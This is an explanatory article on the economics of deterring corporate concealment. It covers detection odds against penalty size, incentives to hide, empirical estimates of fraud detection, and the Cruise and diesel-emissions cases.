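# Deterring corporate concealment: detection odds, penalty size and executive liability

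## What corporate nondisclosure is and how penalties are meant to deter it

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a company backed by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The crash report that Cruise filed the next day with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, described the collision but omitted the dragging.

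Corporate nondisclosure, or concealment, means withholding or misstating technical facts that a company has a legal duty to give a regulator, its own board or the public. Governments try to prevent it mainly by threatening punishment. To judge whether a threat is large enough, economists usually compare what the company gains by hiding the fact with what it would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The comparison applies to makers of chemicals, cars and aircraft, and now to developers of the most capable AI models, who likewise test their own products.

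A company can conceal by making a false statement, by failing to report where the law requires a report, or by telling a half-truth. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the last two in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie stored heavy fuel oil, but its offering documents did not mention a coming international cap on the sulphur in ships' fuel. Its share price fell 41 percent when it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and an investor sued. The Court explained that a half-truth is accurate but leaves out a critical qualification, whereas a pure omission is silence. Under the federal securities-fraud rule at issue, investors can sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even one that breaches a separate disclosure regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still act against pure omissions, but fewer parties can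 take action over silence than over a misleading statement. Companies lawfully keep many secrets, so silence counts as concealment only when the company has a duty to disclose.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 records that Cruise, like other operators of automated vehicles, had to report certain crashes within one calendar day and update the report on the tenth, with a written account of what happened before, during and after the impact. Cruise left out of both reports that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian, and first described the dragging on November 3, 2023, a month after the crash. The reports were half-truths, but NHTSA treated them as breaches of the reporting duty and federal prosecutors charged the company with supplying a false record, so the legal categories overlap in practice.

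It is harder to say whether anyone at Cruise weighed up the omission beforehand. In January 2024 Cruise published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had interviewed 88 employees and contractors and read internal documents. The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the oral briefings of October 3, and they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to government. Later that year Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because the review dealt mostly with the briefings and the charge with the written report. But they show how difficult it is, even with internal documents, to tell a careless omission from a calculated one, which is the kind the economic theory deals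 with.

### Why technical facts are easy to hide

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3, but regulators did not learn of it from anything those employees said or wrote that day. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video, as Fortune (2024) reported, and did not correct its press statement once it had the full footage. In other companies the board does not know either, because directors see what executives choose to bring them and a bad test result can stay inside an engineering department for years. With the information, regulators could order a recall, directors could replace the managers, customers could stop buying, and investors could sell their shares.

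Concealment is possible because the company designs the tests, runs them and keeps the results. NHTSA noticed even Cruise's omission only after watching video it had requested from the company, according to an agency statement quoted by SFist (2024). In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) studied DuPont, which released the toxic chemical PFOA for decades, and asked why legal liability, regulation and reputation had all failed to stop it. One reason common to all three failures was that DuPont controlled most of the information and the timing of its release. In the published version, Shapira and Zingales (2026) treat the simultaneous failure of all three as the general condition under which a company can profit by doing harm.

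The usual argument for public inspectors is also about information. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) write in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* that private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them, because the prospect of damages motivates victims to bring what they know to court. When victims do not know, as with many environmental and safety violations, society may have to rely on public investigators. Technical concealment makes public investigation harder too, because investigators often have to start from the company's own data.

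### Becker's condition

The modern theory of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. Becker proposed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources for something else. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. He meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and denied that it required offenders to have "perfect knowledge" or make "lightning-fast calculation".

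The algebra is short. Suppose an offence brings in an income Y, and with probability p it also brings a punishment equivalent to losing a sum f. The offender's expected utility is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value that the offender places on each outcome. For a decision-maker who is risk neutral, meaning one who cares only about the average result, the expression reduces to Y − pf. The offence pays as long as Y is larger than p times f.

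For a company, write G for the gain: what it earns or saves by concealing, compared with disclosing or complying. Write S for the sanction, which covers everything the company loses on discovery, including fines, damages, repair costs and lost business. The threat of punishment deters concealment when

p × S > G.

The left-hand side is the expected sanction. A penalty that arrives years later weighs less, so a full calculation also discounts S for delay.

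The probability p is the chance that concealment is both discovered and punished, so a discovery that no one can prove in court does not raise it. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, points out that deterrence depends on the probability the firm perceives, whatever the true odds. An agency that quietly doubles its inspections therefore gains no deterrence until companies notice.

The break-even probability is the gain from concealment, G, divided by the sanction, S. Concealment is no longer profitable on average when the probability of detection is higher than this. For example, a hypothetical company that would gain $10 million by hiding a defect and lose $50 million if the defect were discovered has a break-even probability of 10/50, or 20 percent. If its managers put the probability of discovery at 10 percent, the expected sanction is $5 million, and concealment leaves the company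 $5 million ahead on average. At 30 percent, the expected sanction is $15 million, and the company does better to disclose.

The deterrence multiplier is 1 divided by p, the chance of discovery. To offset the chance of escape, a penalty must exceed the gain times this multiplier. At a 20 percent chance of discovery the multiplier is 5, so the penalty for a $10 million gain has to exceed $50 million. At 5 percent the multiplier is 20, and the penalty has to exceed $200 million. In this simple form of the theory, a larger penalty and better detection are interchangeable, but this stops being true once attitudes to risk and the ability to pay are taken into account.

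In most of the literature, the penalty is a multiple of the harm rather than the gain. In Craswell's illustration, a violation with a one-in-four chance of punishment calls for a penalty of four times the harm it caused. Explicit statements of this idea go back to Jeremy Bentham. If the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment, the expected fine equals the harm, and a firm will go ahead only if it gains more than others lose, which Polinsky and Shavell regard as the ideal result. A penalty based on the gain is meant to stop the act altogether.

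For a duty to report, the firm's gain is the better base for the penalty. Craswell notes that where the law sets a clear standard and applies it without error, a penalty only has to be large enough to secure compliance. A larger penalty does no damage, because anyone can avoid it by complying. A rule requiring a firm to describe what happened after the crash comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It comes less close where the facts are ambiguous, since Polinsky and Shavell warn that fear of being wrongly found at fault can push firms into excessive precautions, which here might mean sending the regulator too many trivial reports.

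A second advantage of reporting duties is that a company can be punished for withholding information whether or not anyone gets hurt. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a penalty for a dangerous act can deter as well as a larger penalty for the resulting harm, because the act causes harm only some of the time. A smaller penalty is useful when the potential harm exceeds what the company could pay.

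### Why concealment differs from other offences

A company that hides a test result lowers p, the probability of detection, by the same act that the law forbids, whereas a burglar has little control over the local police force. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for instance, carried software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only while the test lasted, so the same software both broke the law and hid the violation.

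Ordinary compensation therefore deters too little. *Regulation* magazine's *New Light on Punitive Damages* (1986) argues that if a wrongdoer who deliberately causes and conceals harm pays only the victim's loss, and only when someone finds out, the expected payment will often be smaller than the immediate gain. Shapira and Zingales similarly found that, under reasonable assumptions about detection, polluting was the profitable choice for DuPont when it made the decision, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to health.

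A second consequence is that bigger fines can fail to deter concealment because they give firms more reason to hide the evidence. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2021), in *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement*, recount how governments came to realise that very strict corporate liability strengthens a firm's incentive to hide what its employees have done. Suppose the invented company's managers put the odds of discovery at 15 percent. With a $50 million sanction, the expected loss is $7.5 million, less than the $10 million gain, so they conceal. If the legislature doubled the sanction to $100 million and the odds stayed the same, the expected loss would be $15 million, which would deter them. But if the managers respond by restricting the test data to a handful of people, and the odds fall to 8 percent, the expected loss is $8 million, still less than the gain from concealment.

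The correct multiplier is higher when a violation is better hidden, so no fixed number suits every case. Craswell found few if any legal systems that adjust the multiplier case by case. American antitrust law, for example, awards every successful plaintiff three times the damage. That multiplier is right for a violation with a one-in-three chance of being punished, but too low if the chance is smaller.

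### The kinds of sanction

A civil fine, or civil penalty, is a payment to the government for breaking a regulatory rule, and an agency can often settle the case without a trial. Cruise, for example, agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, submit a plan for correcting its reporting, and report regularly on its operations for at least two years. The statute counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so the maximum penalty grows the longer a company withholds information.

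A criminal fine also goes to the state, but prosecutors must meet a higher burden of proof to get one. It tends to bring other losses, among which Auriol and colleagues list damage to reputation and exclusion from public contracts and some investment funds. They add that many countries can impose much the same penalties on a company through criminal or civil enforcement, so the distinction matters less than it may seem.

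Damages normally go to the victims. Compensatory damages cover their loss, and punitive damages are added to that. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that punitive damages should bring the total to the harm multiplied by one over the probability of being held liable, which is the same multiplier applied in court. Who receives the money makes little difference to deterrence, but it has some effect on detection because victims who expect to collect have a reason to investigate.

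Many corporate criminal cases end in a settlement that avoids prosecution. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the company pays and reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted the charge, paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and promised to cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If it breaks the agreement within three years, prosecutors can revive the case. In explaining the terms, they credited Cruise with publishing its internal investigation, sharing privileged documents, and parting with the employees it had identified as responsible.

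Such agreements save years of litigation and reward cooperation, but Auriol and colleagues argue that their flexibility weakens deterrence if companies believe they can negotiate their way out of a serious penalty. Their review of 50 cases in five European countries found enforcement below the level needed for deterrence. The data were thin, and because the cases concerned bribery, money laundering and cartels, they apply to technical concealment only by analogy.

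Economists add up all of these consequences, whatever their legal category, including losses that no court or agency imposed as a fine. Cruise's civil and criminal fines, for example, totaled $2 million. Well before it paid either fine, California had suspended its driverless permits, and the company had halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its vehicles (Fortune, September 2024).

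## When the odds of detection matter more than the size of the penalty

For a risk-neutral company, the expected sanction is the chance of detection times the size of the sanction (p × S), so doubling either one deters equally. If a regulator catches 20 percent of violators and imposes a $50 million sanction on each, the expected sanction is $10 million. It is the same if the regulator catches 10 percent and imposes $100 million, or catches 1 percent and imposes $1 billion, but the last arrangement needs the fewest inspectors. Becker concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, society loses least when the probability of conviction is close to zero and the fine is high enough to make up for it.

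*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives a short proof that the best fine equals the offender's total wealth. If the fine is lower, the government can raise it and spend less on enforcement, so that the odds of detection fall but the expected fine stays the same. Offenders behave as before and the public saves money. Becker thought this reasoning helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders. Harsh sentences for the few who are caught seem to cost almost nothing compared with police and judges.

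Many economists find the result unrealistic and have looked for the assumption that produces it. There are several candidates, and relaxing them does not always strengthen the case for detection over larger penalties.

### Risk, wealth and the size of the fine

Becker showed that an offender's attitude to risk determines whether the odds of detection or the size of the penalty deters more. A risk-averse manager fears a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion more than a 20 percent chance of losing $50 million, although the expected loss is $10 million in both cases. A large penalty therefore deters such a manager better than frequent inspections do. Only someone who likes risk responds more to the odds. So if companies are cautious, this part of the theory supports relying on severe penalties.

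Large companies may be close to risk-neutral. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, defended that assumption by arguing that the risk is small or that investors can spread it across their other holdings. Executives cannot spread the risk of prison. Polinsky and Shavell consider it plausible that the early part of a sentence hurts most, because prison carries a stigma and people give less weight to distant years. If so, a likely short sentence deters an executive more than an unlikely long one with the same expected prison time.

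A company cannot lose more than it owns, so raising the fine beyond that amount adds no deterrence, while raising the odds of detection does. Suppose a company with assets of $100 million would gain $10 million from concealment. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the fine has to exceed $200 million, which the company cannot pay. The most it can lose is $100 million, so the expected sanction is at most $5 million. A statutory fine of $1 billion would not change this, but raising the odds of detection above 10 percent would deter the company. In general, no fine can deter a company unless the chance of detection is greater than the gain from concealment divided by the company's total assets. The amount a company can actually lose may be lower still, since Polinsky and Shavell note that firms can move assets to related legal entities.

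It is less clear how often the ceiling on penalties matters. Polinsky and Shavell observed that fines for corporate health and safety violations were "frequently minuscule in relation to corporate assets", which leaves plenty of room to raise them. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2023), in *Corporate criminals in a market context*, start from the problem that governments cannot set penalties high enough to deter the most profitable corporate crimes. Both can be right, because fines may be far below what ordinary violators could pay even if no feasible fine would offset an exceptional gain.

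The levers are also unequal in practice because a fine is only part of S. Polinsky and Shavell report, for example, that American tax authorities audited 1.7 percent of individual income tax returns in 1995, and that the usual civil penalty was 20 percent of the underpayment. Someone who underpaid by a dollar could therefore expect to pay 0.017 × $1.20, or about 2 cents. Doubling the penalty to 40 percent would raise that to 2.4 cents, while doubling the audit rate would raise it to 4.1 cents, because an audit recovers the tax itself as well as the penalty. Likewise, a company whose concealment is discovered may owe damages, pay for repairs and lose customers, whatever the statutory fine. Better detection makes the fine and these other losses more likely, whereas a higher fine leaves the other losses unchanged.

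### Delay and misjudged odds

Delay reduces the present value of a sanction, and raising the fine does not shorten the delay. More frequent inspections usually make detection both more likely and earlier, so the penalty can come sooner.

Raising the odds of detection or the penalty can have less effect when offenders misjudge them. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of people who cannot tell probabilities below 1 percent apart and treat them all as 1 percent. If the true chance of detection is half a percent, an agency that spends money to double it won't deter these people any more than before. Polinsky and Shavell also note that if offenders know only the range of possible sentences, raising the average within that range may have very little effect. Managers who are sure that nobody will ever find out are harder to deter, because they expect to pay nothing however large the fine is.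 The agency first has to convince them that they could be caught.

### When a company can pay to hide

The analysis so far assumes the government sets p. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, studied offenders who can spend money to lower their chance of being caught, and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. The earlier example of a company that restricted its test data to a handful of people treated hiding as free, but companies usually have to pay for staff time, duplicate records, legal advice, or engineering work to make a product behave well in a test.

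Suppose a company faces a 30 percent chance of detection and can cut it to 10 percent by spending $10 million on concealment. If the sanction is $50 million, the company expects to lose $15 million either way. Without concealment, that is all expected sanction, and with concealment, it is the $10 million spent plus an expected sanction of $5 million. If the legislature doubles the sanction to $100 million, the expected cost without concealment doubles to $30 million. But the company can spend the $10 million on concealment and face an expected sanction of $10 million, so its expected cost rises only to $20 million.

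| Sanction if caught ($ million) | Expected cost without hiding | Expected cost with hiding | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | Does not hide |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | Indifferent |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | Hides |
| 200 | 60 | 30 | Hides |

A violation worth $25 million to this company would still be profitable after the increase, although a $100 million sanction at the original odds of detection would have been more than enough to deter it. Because the company hides the violation, the sanction would have to exceed $150 million to deter it.

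The general condition is simple. If hiding costs c and lowers the chance of detection from p₀ to p₁, it pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × S > c.

The left-hand side grows with S, so a larger sanction makes hiding more worthwhile. In the example, the threshold is $10 million divided by 0.2, or $50 million. Each extra million dollars of sanction adds $300,000 to the company's expected cost below that threshold, but only $100,000 above it.

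Most companies can choose how much to spend on hiding misconduct. Such a company keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected sanction by a dollar. In symbols, it picks the c that minimises c + p(c) × S, which means −p′(c) × S = 1, where p′(c) is the change in the odds of detection from one more dollar of hiding. A larger S leads the company to spend more on hiding, which lowers p, so each further increase in the sanction deters less than the one before. A larger penalty never becomes counterproductive in this model, because it always raises the company's expected cost. But the money spent on hiding is a real loss to society, whereas a fine moves money from the company to the treasury.

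Better detection does not always help either. If the regulator doubled both probabilities in the example, to 60 and 20 percent, and left the sanction at $50 million, the company would still hide and still expect to lose $20 million, exactly as if the sanction had doubled. It helps more to raise p₁ alone, the chance of catching a company that has tried to hide. With a $100 million sanction, raising p₁ from 10 to 20 percent increases the expected cost of hiding to $30 million. The company then gains nothing by hiding, and the larger penalty has its full effect. Inspectors can raise p₁ by running tests that the company cannot prepare for, whereas reading the company's own reports does little.

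### Fines that discourage honest reports

Harford's paper is closer to the problem of disclosure because the factory in its model decides both how much to pollute and how much of that pollution to report. The factory always pays a fine on any excess it reports. It pays for unreported excess only if the authority finds out, but then it owes the original fine plus a penalty for the false report.

In a hypothetical example, a factory pays a fine of $100 per tonne of pollution, plus an extra $300 for each hidden tonne that is discovered. The chance of discovery is 30 percent. Reporting a tonne costs $100, while hiding it costs an average of 0.3 × ($100 + $300), or $120, so the factory reports. If the government doubles only the pollution fine, to $200, reporting costs $200 and hiding costs an average of 0.3 × ($200 + $300), or $150, so the factory hides the tonne. To make reporting cheaper than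 hiding, the extra penalty must be more than (1 − p)/p times the fine, where p is the chance of discovery. At 30 percent, that is about 2.3 times the fine, or $467 when the fine is $200.

Harford's general result is similar but less stark. A higher fine for pollution reduces actual pollution, but when the fine is proportional to the excess, it will very likely also widen the gap between actual and reported pollution. He called this "a degree of conflict" between discouraging pollution and getting honest reports. In the same proportional case, a higher penalty for false reporting makes reports more honest without changing how much the factory pollutes. A legislature that raises only the pollution fine is therefore likely to make the reports it depends on less reliable. American law at the time had the two penalties backwards. The federal water and air pollution statutes that Harford cites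 allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for violating a standard but only up to $10,000 for falsifying records, though either could also bring a prison term.

### The case for large penalties

Penalties are still necessary. If the penalty S is zero, the expected sanction is zero at any detection probability p, so even a company that is certain to be caught loses nothing.

Forcing a company to comply is a weak sanction. *Environmental Enforcement* (*The Regulatory Review*, 2012) gives the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's figures for fiscal 2011: 19,000 inspections, $168 million in fines, and about $19 billion that enforcement required companies to invest in pollution control. The fines were less than 1 percent of the investment. Where companies were ordered to install equipment that the law already required, the order ended their gain from delay but did not take back what they had already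 saved. A company that expects only such an order is better off delaying compliance until it is inspected.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that society should probably deter more in many areas and that higher fines were a cheap way to do it. They cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged only 33 percent of the harm done, although it left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Auriol and colleagues add that companies will not police themselves adequately unless they face both a risk of detection by a government agency and a sanction afterwards. Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, described environmental laws that nobody monitors or enforces as "largely nonbinding guidance". The argument for detection is therefore about where the next dollar or statute would do the most good. Where fines are trivial, as they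 often were when Polinsky and Shavell wrote, raising them may well do more good than improving detection.

### What the tests show

The belief that certainty deters more than severity comes largely from research on street crime. Becker cited two 1960s studies that compared American states on seven felonies, including murder, robbery and car theft. Higher odds of conviction and heavier punishment were both associated with less crime, and the odds usually had the larger effect. Criminologists still argue that certainty matters more, most prominently Daniel Nagin in a 2013 review for economists.

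This suggests that potential offenders respond to the risk of being caught. The ranking of detection odds above penalty size is harder to apply to companies. A more severe penalty for a felony mostly means more years in prison, and a company cannot go to prison. Street offenders are also usually poor. Polinsky and Shavell cite a survey in which almost half of American jail inmates had earned less than $600 in the month before their arrest. A company, by contrast, can pay a substantial fine, take legal advice and control much of the evidence. Becker also took the felony results as a sign that those offenders liked risk, and there is no particular reason to assume that a company's board does.

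Research on companies is thinner. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies, ranging from agency records to surveys that asked managers what they would do in hypothetical situations. They sorted the results by type of intervention and averaged them. Of 25 average effects, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

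Across ten company-level results, punitive sanctions had an average correlation with compliance of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, and the margin of error included zero. The findings on regulatory policy, which covers inspections and agency resources, conflicted. Eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a large and statistically significant deterrent effect, while eighteen correlational results averaged slightly below zero. Combinations of several interventions had a higher average correlation of 0.11 at company level, which was statistically significant but accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending.

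Simpson and colleagues speculate that heavy regulation may sometimes provoke defiance. A more mundane explanation for the negative results is that agencies inspect the plants they already suspect, so inspections and violations are correlated in the data even if the inspections work. The review could not settle the question because most of the studies lacked the methods to rule out such spurious relationships.

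*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a review by much the same team, narrowed the material to 80 results from 58 studies. It again found that regulatory policy was the only single intervention that significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so consistently, while combinations of interventions deterred both companies and individuals. They recommend a mixture of measures that includes regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in this one. The two reviews share authors and studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The criminologist John Braithwaite, in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), welcomed the number of useful studies the team had found, but he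 too saw limits in most of the tests.

Research on pollution provides good evidence that enforcement works. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that inspections and enforcement actions significantly reduce both emissions and violations. They also noted, according to a summary in *The Regulatory Review*, *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution*, that firms the government had already targeted for alleged violations were substantially less likely to commit further ones. The evidence is weaker on whether inspections or penalties produce this effect, since an inspection that finds a violation often leads to a penalty.

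Few studies separate the effect of detection odds from that of penalty size. As recently as 2023, in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen presented their work on wastewater from American chemical plants as the first systematic comparison in environmental protection, and they called the evidence from other fields mixed. Their earlier study, *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (2012), gave hypothetical scenarios to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the Clean Water Act. The managers were equally sensitive to a larger fine and a likelier one. This is Becker's original result, and it counts against any claim that certainty always matters more. But the scenarios stated the odds, so managers could not lower them, and the ability to do so is what makes concealment different.

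The newest review, *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), complicates the idea of a single probability of detection for every company, though it does not compare certainty with severity. It examined 33 studies that followed companies over time in Europe, Australia and the United States. Many companies offended occasionally, some chronically and others not at all. Criminal sanctions were rare, so the studies provide little evidence about the effects of severe punishment. They are more useful for deciding where to inspect, because an agency that can identify the chronic offenders can raise the odds of detecting their offenses without inspecting everyone else more often.

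## How often concealment is detected, and by whom

The detection probability p is much harder to establish than the size of a fine, because a list of punished companies doesn't show how many offenders escaped detection. A regulator that punishes 50 companies in a year may have caught every offender or only one in twenty.

To estimate p, researchers need an independent estimate of all violations, including undetected ones. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, describe several attempts to do this for American accounting fraud. A survey of 169 chief financial officers suggested that 18 percent of firms manage their reported earnings to misrepresent performance. A model that scores companies on warning signs in their accounts, such as unpaid invoices growing faster than sales, also put the share of manipulators at 18 percent a year. Neither method is very reliable,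 because executives may not know about manipulation or admit to it, and a model built from known frauds may miss other kinds.

Dyck and colleagues instead looked for an event that suddenly exposed some companies to much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. They could then measure how much more fraud came to light in those companies than in others.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

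The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. It also audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke that autumn, and Andersen collapsed as a result. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to find anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for the next scandal.

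Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The new scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct, because it was already under way.

If Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and if the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, the detection rate among those clients equals the true rate of fraud. Dividing the detection rate at other companies by this rate gives the share of fraud that is normally detected. Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct, and the percentages in the table are calculated from their counts and ratios.

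| Type of misconduct | Cases | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 14.4% | 4.9% | 0.34 |
| Securities-fraud class actions | 63 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.52 |

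Their best estimate pools the first two rows, because auditors are well placed to find that kind of misconduct. The pooled detection rate is 0.33, or one fraud in three, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The deterrence multiplier is then about 3, and plausibly from 2.2 to 4.1. The estimate also implies that about 10 percent of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, although companies settled the detected cases and no court established intent.

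On eight measures of actual or suspected fraud between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients never scored worse than other companies, which supports the assumption that they were no worse than other auditors' clients. A jury did convict Andersen, but the charge was obstruction of justice, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. If the scrutiny had only sped up the discovery of frauds that would have come out anyway, there should have been fewer left to discover at the former Andersen clients.

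The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge, and it makes the normal detection rate look too high. If the new auditors and journalists found only four-fifths of the fraud, the normal rate would be about 27 percent instead of 33. Enron also made auditors and regulators more alert at companies that had never used Andersen, which inflates the estimate further. However, a nervous new auditor may insist on correcting accounts that were merely debatable, which would make normal detection look worse than it was. The first row of the table is also uncertain because it rests on seven frauds at former Andersen clients and fourteen elsewhere.

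For technical facts, a detection rate of one in three is probably too high. A new auditor checks the accounts and has no particular reason to examine crash reports or emissions data. The class actions in the table include some similar cases, in which a company failed to tell investors about an underlying violation. For example, the auction house Sotheby's did not disclose that part of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Dyck and colleagues doubt that the extra scrutiny exposed all such omissions, so they treat the 0.47 for class actions as an upper bound. The figure for smaller companies was only 0.29, most likely because lawyers have less to gain from suing them.

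The estimated detection rate also depends heavily on what counts as a violation. One statistical model that Dyck and colleagues cite, which covers any manipulation of accounts, implies that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate them and that only 6 percent of the manipulation is detected. The multiplier would then be about 17. The hypothetical company that gains $10 million by hiding a defect and loses $50 million if discovered would do better financially to disclose if the chance of discovery is one in three, because its expected loss is nearly $17 million. At 6 percent, the expected loss is $3 million, which is less than the gain from hiding the defect.

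Estimates for cartels are mostly lower than one in three, but they measure different things. Bryant and Eckard (1991) used how long American price-fixing conspiracies lasted before prosecutors charged them to estimate that the chance of getting caught in any one year was at most 13 to 17 percent. At 15 percent a year, a cartel that runs for six years has a 62 percent chance of discovery. But the sample contained only cartels that the authorities eventually caught, so the true odds are lower. Ormosi (2014) used a technique from ecology that estimates the size of an animal population from how often the same individuals turn up again. He found that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of companies that join cartels.

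### Who finds it

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, an earlier study by the same team (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined how all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part, although financial fraud is not their main business. Detection did not depend on the obvious candidates, investors, auditors and the SEC.

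The SEC's limited budget helps explain its small role in detecting concealment. Between 2001 and 2014 it issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors filed about 220 class actions. It also failed to act on six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud.

Dyck and colleagues found that people were significantly more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or could be paid for exposing it. Whistleblower awards are based on the idea that payment encourages people to come forward. The chance of a better reputation had little effect, except on journalists working on large cases. Access especially helps employees when the hidden fact is technical, because an outsider may not know what to look for. But access alone is not enough, since more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before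 the federal regulator did.

These findings cover only exposed frauds, and the undetected majority may differ. If employees rarely report a certain kind of concealment, for example, it will hardly appear in the data. The study is therefore better evidence about which detection channels work than about where detection still fails.

Competitors may also detect concealment. They understand the technology, and they lose sales to a company that breaks the rules to make a cheaper or more attractive product. A company concealing something therefore has to worry about its rivals, unless they are doing the same.

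### When rivals conceal together

In 2007 the European Union announced a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, cutting permitted emissions from 0.18 to 0.08 grams per kilometre for new models from September 2014. Makers of larger diesels met the limit mainly by spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. They wanted the tank of fluid to last until the car's annual service, so a smaller tank meant less fluid per kilometre and dirtier exhaust. A larger tank cost more and took up luggage space.

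*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen coordinated the size of the fluid tanks in their cars. Regulators could see the tanks but could not easily tell how much fluid a given engine needed, and relied on laboratory tests that did not reflect ordinary driving. The 2024 working-paper version models when a company would join such an arrangement.

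Let π be a company's profit before penalties, K its expected penalty for breaking the emissions rule (its p × S), and A the penalty it expects for conspiring. The company joins if

π(together) − K(together) − A ≥ π(no agreement) − K(no agreement).

This is the participation condition. Any of the companies could also have fitted small tanks on its own. If that had paid better than the outcome without an agreement, it would have done so, and therefore

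π(no agreement) − K(no agreement) ≥ π(alone) − K(alone).

Putting the two together gives

K(alone) − K(together) ≥ π(alone) − π(together) + A.

The right-hand side is positive because a company that violates alone takes customers from its compliant rivals and earns more than it would if they all violated. A company that still prefers to violate together with its rivals must therefore expect a smaller penalty for doing so than for violating alone.

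Suppose a carmaker earns, before penalties, €100 million if it complies, €130 million if it alone violates the rules and €115 million if its rivals violate them too. If it expects €40 million in penalties for violating alone, it would keep only €90 million, so it complies. If the expected penalty falls to €10 million when they all violate, it would keep €105 million, so it joins them. An economist who can estimate the profits but not the penalties can still infer that acting together cut the carmaker's expected penalty by at least €15 million, the profit it gave up by not being the only violator.

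Alé-Chilet and colleagues offer three reasons why the expected penalty might fall. Blame spreads when several companies are caught, so each loses less. Customers who distrust one brand have less reason to switch if all the likely alternatives are tainted too. In a simulation, reputational damage cost BMW 26 percent less, Daimler 22 percent less and Volkswagen 43 percent less when the other two companies suffered it as well. Governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry. Member states enforce the EU's emission standards, and carmaking employs 11 percent of Germany's manufacturing workers.

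Joint violation also discourages rivals from reporting each other, since a company with undersized tanks of its own would risk exposing itself. Rivals would otherwise have had a considerable incentive to report. If Daimler had violated alone, 47 percent of its extra profit would have come at the expense of BMW and Volkswagen. The corresponding shares would have been 39 percent for BMW and 25 percent for Volkswagen.

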